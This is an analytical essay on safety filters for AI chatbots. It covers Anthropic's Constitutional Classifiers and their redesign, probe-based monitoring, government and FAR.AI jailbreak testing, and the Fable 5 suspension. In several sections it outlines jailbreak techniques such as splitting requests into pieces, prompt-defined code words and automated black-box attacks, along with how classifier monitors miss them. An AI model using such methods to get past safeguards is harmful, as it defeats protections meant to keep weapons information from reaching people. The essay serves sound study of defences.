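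Whether this replaces patching depends partly on what the added sentence contains. A human moderator would also need to be told about a new song or a change in the rules. But if the operator has to add that a particular disguised insult is still an insult, which any child could see, the filter has failed to understand something and the sentence is a patch in the old sense. Policy-reading models make both kinds of update faster, but only better understanding would make the second kind unnecessary.

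Somebody also has to discover what needs changing. Kath and colleagues describe LLM-Sentry, a system in which people keep adding harmful and harmless prompts to a collection that a filter consults, so that it can respond to new attacks without retraining. People still decide the difficult cases. According to the same survey, language models have made it easier for attackers to produce abuse that is different every time and tailored to its target. If new evasions become easier to write as quickly as patches do, the operator will patch faster without gaining an advantage over attackers.

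## Filters that guard AI chatbots

Players and spammers write for people, but someone who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent writes for a machine. The request has to get past the filter in a form the chatbot can understand, and the answer has to get past it in a form the person can understand. Developers also train most chatbots to refuse such requests, so the filter is a second line of defence.

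This filter has a harder job than a game's because the chatbot may be able to decode messages that the filter can't, a gap that Ball and colleagues used in their proof. But the operator has two advantages. The policy can be narrow, covering a few kinds of weapon rather than everything that might upset somebody. The filter also has much more text to examine, because instructions for making a weapon must be detailed and correct to be useful, while an insult needs only a few words.

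### Turning written rules into training examples

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a filter of this kind in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company made it.

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that the filter should permit or block. Recipes for mustard are permitted, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are forbidden.
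2. Claude writes a large number of prompts and answers of every kind on the list.
3. The researchers vary these examples by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. They train one classifier to judge prompts and another to judge answers, adding harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false alarms.

Anthropic doesn't need to wait for real people to ask about nerve agents, and it can generate new examples whenever it changes the rules. This partly answers Gillespie's objection that training data never includes abuse that appeared after the data was collected. Claude can write forbidden requests that nobody has sent yet, but the disguises in step 3 still imitate known jailbreaks.

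Anthropic tested the filter on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The filter cut the share that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4% (440 attempts). It raised computing costs by 23.7%. It also raised the share of harmless requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Anthropic then challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. The filter held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four people had obtained answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests, and considered another a borderline case.

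The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a would-be poisoner would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week. Normally, it would have investigated people who kept triggering the filter and patched any weakness they found.

### Judging the question and the answer together

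*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Hoagy Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong with this design and how Anthropic replaced it. Attackers had split forbidden requests into harmless-looking pieces for the chatbot to reassemble. They had also persuaded it to answer in code words that made sense only to somebody who had seen the prompt. The classifier that judged answers never saw the prompt, so it couldn't tell what the code words meant.

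If Ella explains her "nice weather" code to a chatbot and asks for a poem about nice weather, a filter that checks only the poem will let it through, but one that also checks her prompt will have her explanation of the code. Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that checks each part of the answer together with the prompt.

This needed 50% more computing power, so the researchers divided the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little computing power checks every conversation and sends the suspicious ones to a better classifier, which decides whether to block them. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage, because a user whose conversation is flagged there will usually notice nothing.

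The final version saves even more computation by reusing the chatbot's own calculations. As a chatbot produces each token (a word or part of a word), it computes thousands of numbers that represent the conversation so far. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds the results to get a harmfulness score. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

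The probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Suppose the system blocks anything above 1, and a disguised answer scores −0.5 from the classifier but 3 from the probe. The final score is 1.425, so the system blocks the answer even though the classifier scored it as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which is why combining the probe with a classifier helps.

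The probe may also catch disguised requests that would fool a small first-stage model like Roblox's, because the chatbot's internal state may reveal what a request means once the chatbot has decoded it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that this state is much harder for attackers to manipulate than the chatbot's final answer.

Paid testers attacked each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack is serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

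| Version | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the final version that got all eight questions answered in that much detail. Testers had found four such attacks on the separate classifiers, after 27 hours on average, and one on the classifier that judged prompt and answer together, after 100 hours.

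These numbers are small. If the final version had been exactly as easy to attack as the separate classifiers, testers would have found between three and four serious attacks in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The saving in computing power is much more certain.

The refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop because it compares the rate with the 0.38-point increase measured in 2025. At 0.05%, the filter would refuse only 500 of every million requests. If ten requests in a million were really forbidden, at least 490 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes, so the filter's precision would be 2% at best. Meta could not run Facebook with such low precision, but a chatbot's users may tolerate it when it affects one request in 2,000.

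### Was the redesign a patch?

Anthropic redesigned the filter after seeing particular evasions, but didn't train it to recognise them. The new classifier, which judged prompts and answers together, was trained in the same way as the old prompt classifier, with no special training for its new task. It appeared to do better, though the numbers were small, because it had information that the old answer classifier lacked. This repair is more general than a patch for particular evasions, since it should work against any code that the user explains in the prompt, including codes not yet invented.

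It did not end the need for patches. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the paid testing programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, announced an automated attack that had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers even though the attacker could see only whether the filter had blocked each input.

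*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested that attack on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% of the prompts got past the classifier that Anthropic then used to judge prompts and answers together, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. Cunningham and colleagues had found that two older jailbreaks reduced Claude's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. The newer result weakens the hope, which those jailbreaks had encouraged, that people who disguise their requests will get worse answers. As chatbots become better at decoding, they may answer disguised requests as well as plain ones.

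### From ten minutes to seven hours

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were close in accuracy to those of a similar model without safeguards.

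But finding them had become harder in some cases. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in ten minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the later one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The comparison shows what a determined developer can achieve, but it doesn't show how much the whole industry has improved, because it involves only two systems and biology is one of the topics that developers defend best.

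The institute found little sign that more capable models resist attack better. In data from a public contest, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. The strength of a model's safeguards seemed to depend mainly on how much effort the developer had put into them. A more capable model could be easier to attack if it understood a language or code that a weaker filter did not.

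The contest results challenge the view that better understanding would end the need for patches. Supporters of that view can reply that the contest measured whether models behaved well rather than whether they understood the requests, but in that case better understanding alone is not enough.

### A price for breaking each chatbot

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, published a comparison of four leading chatbots. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined 67 building blocks from known jailbreaks into 1,500 attacks. They generated 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. They also prepared 360 forbidden requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

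The researchers tested the attacks in stages because trying every attack with every request on all four models would have taken more than two million conversations. They first tried each attack on eight requests per topic and kept those that succeeded on at least half. They repeated this with 24 other requests, then tested the remaining attacks on all 72 requests for the topic. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75%.

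| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, had until recently been pessimistic about such defences, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* Two models withstood everything his group tried. The $14,000 figure is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend on random search to find a working attack on them, if one exists. Even if one random attack in 334 worked, all 1,000 attempts would fail about 5% of the time. The prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

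More importantly, Timm and colleagues used a static test, which left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, although they consider these particularly effective against the best-defended models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the comparison "a floor, not a clean bill of health". In EvoHarmBench, repeated rewriting doubled the miss rate of every moderator. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might do better, but FAR.AI's results can't show that.

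An attacker could break Grok and Gemini by combining old ideas in new ways, and Timm and colleagues point out that other companies already use defences that stop these attacks. Grok's developer had also improved its defences only for biology. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in the next version, Grok 4.5, but on every other topic they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

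### The patch to Fable 5

Fable 5 had already needed a patch before FAR.AI tested it. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to the model, apparently because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws. The company said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but somebody probably would eventually.

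Anthropic responded by training a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The Decoder reported that it stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during everyday programming. Two days before the shutdown, Fortune (2026) had quoted a warning to users that they might see "more false positives as we refine these classifiers". Access returned about two weeks after the order, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The model that withstood FAR.AI's test in mid-July had therefore been patched recently.

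Jailbreaks still sometimes work on later models. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of yielding to a single jailbreak attempt about chemical weapons, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7% chance. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries for an even chance of at least one success against Astra, and about 12 against Neon. One success would still achieve much less than a universal jailbreak.

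### Why narrow filters have an easier job

A strict filter does little harm when few innocent users go near the forbidden topic. If one request in 2,000 came close to making chemical weapons, an operator could block every such request and refuse only 0.05% of traffic. But a game that blocked everything close to an insult would have to stop players from talking about each other. The premise that patches must be narrow to spare ordinary speech is therefore much weaker for weapons than for insults.

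The UK institute's tests fit this explanation. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an institute researcher, reports that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have also worked harder on biology, so the narrowness of the topic can't explain the whole difference.

Filters can block legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. In cybersecurity, programmers who want to fix software look for the same flaws as criminals who want to exploit it, so the patch to Fable 5 got in the way of ordinary work, as Club Penguin's patches sometimes did. FAR.AI had a similar difficulty with chemistry and explosives. Its experts partly disagreed about which requests were clearly harmful, because many of the procedures have legitimate uses.

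People agree more about what breaks the policy when the topic is clear. Instructions for spreading a disease are dangerous whoever sends them, but "my cholo" can be an insult or a greeting. Two FAR.AI annotators judging whether answers gave usable help reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80, compared with 0.522 for people applying Facebook's rules to Arabic posts.

Longer answers are also easier to catch. If a filter had a 10% chance of recognising each paragraph of a disguised answer, and the chances were independent, it would stop a 20-paragraph answer 88% of the time but a one-paragraph insult only 10% of the time. The real advantage is smaller, because a disguise that works in one paragraph will probably work in the next. Each extra paragraph could also trigger a false alarm, so Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training to keep a single odd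 word from counting too much.

Filters that read a model's internal state still have difficulty with broad policies. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal state of Llama 3.1, an open model. The classifiers missed about 19% of the harmful examples on two collections that each cover a dozen or more kinds of harm, including violence and hate speech. They missed only 1.5% on a third collection, which contains harmful requests without any jailbreak. The model was small by current standards and all three tests used fixed examples, so the results don't show how a better model would do against people who kept trying.

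### What a rising cost of attack can show

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours shows that repeated repairs can achieve something lasting. If every patch had just moved the attacker to an equally easy method, the time would not have risen. Seven hours of expert work is enough to put off a curious teenager, for whom the answer isn't worth the trouble, but it may mean little to a terrorist group that has been planning for a year.

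The effort needed to jailbreak a chatbot can also fall again. The institute's figure measures an expert's time, which an automated attack may largely replace. Other people can also reuse a universal jailbreak once somebody has found it. If 1,000 people shared one that took seven hours to find, the work would average about 25 seconds per person. Sharing it so widely would also help the developer notice and patch it, perhaps with imitations like those Peng and colleagues used in Rapid Response. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks.

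An attacker can usually choose between chatbots too. If Grok and Fable can both help with a cyberattack, the attacker only has to pay Grok's price, which FAR.AI put at $24 for that topic. Better filters on Fable would then protect Anthropic's reputation more than the public. They protect the public mainly where the best-defended models can do something the others can't.

Price also doesn't measure how much harm a jailbreak allows. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed grading jailbreaks by the ability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. If Anthropic's account is right, the method that took Fable 5 offline would have scored low on ability unlocked and scope.

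Making attacks harder can be useful even if the effect is temporary. The UK institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and criminals being able to use it easily. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. Filters can't extend it indefinitely, because anyone who downloads an open model can switch its filter off. In December 2025 the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a filter that kept attackers out of a closed model for a year would still be holding after open models had gained the same abilities.
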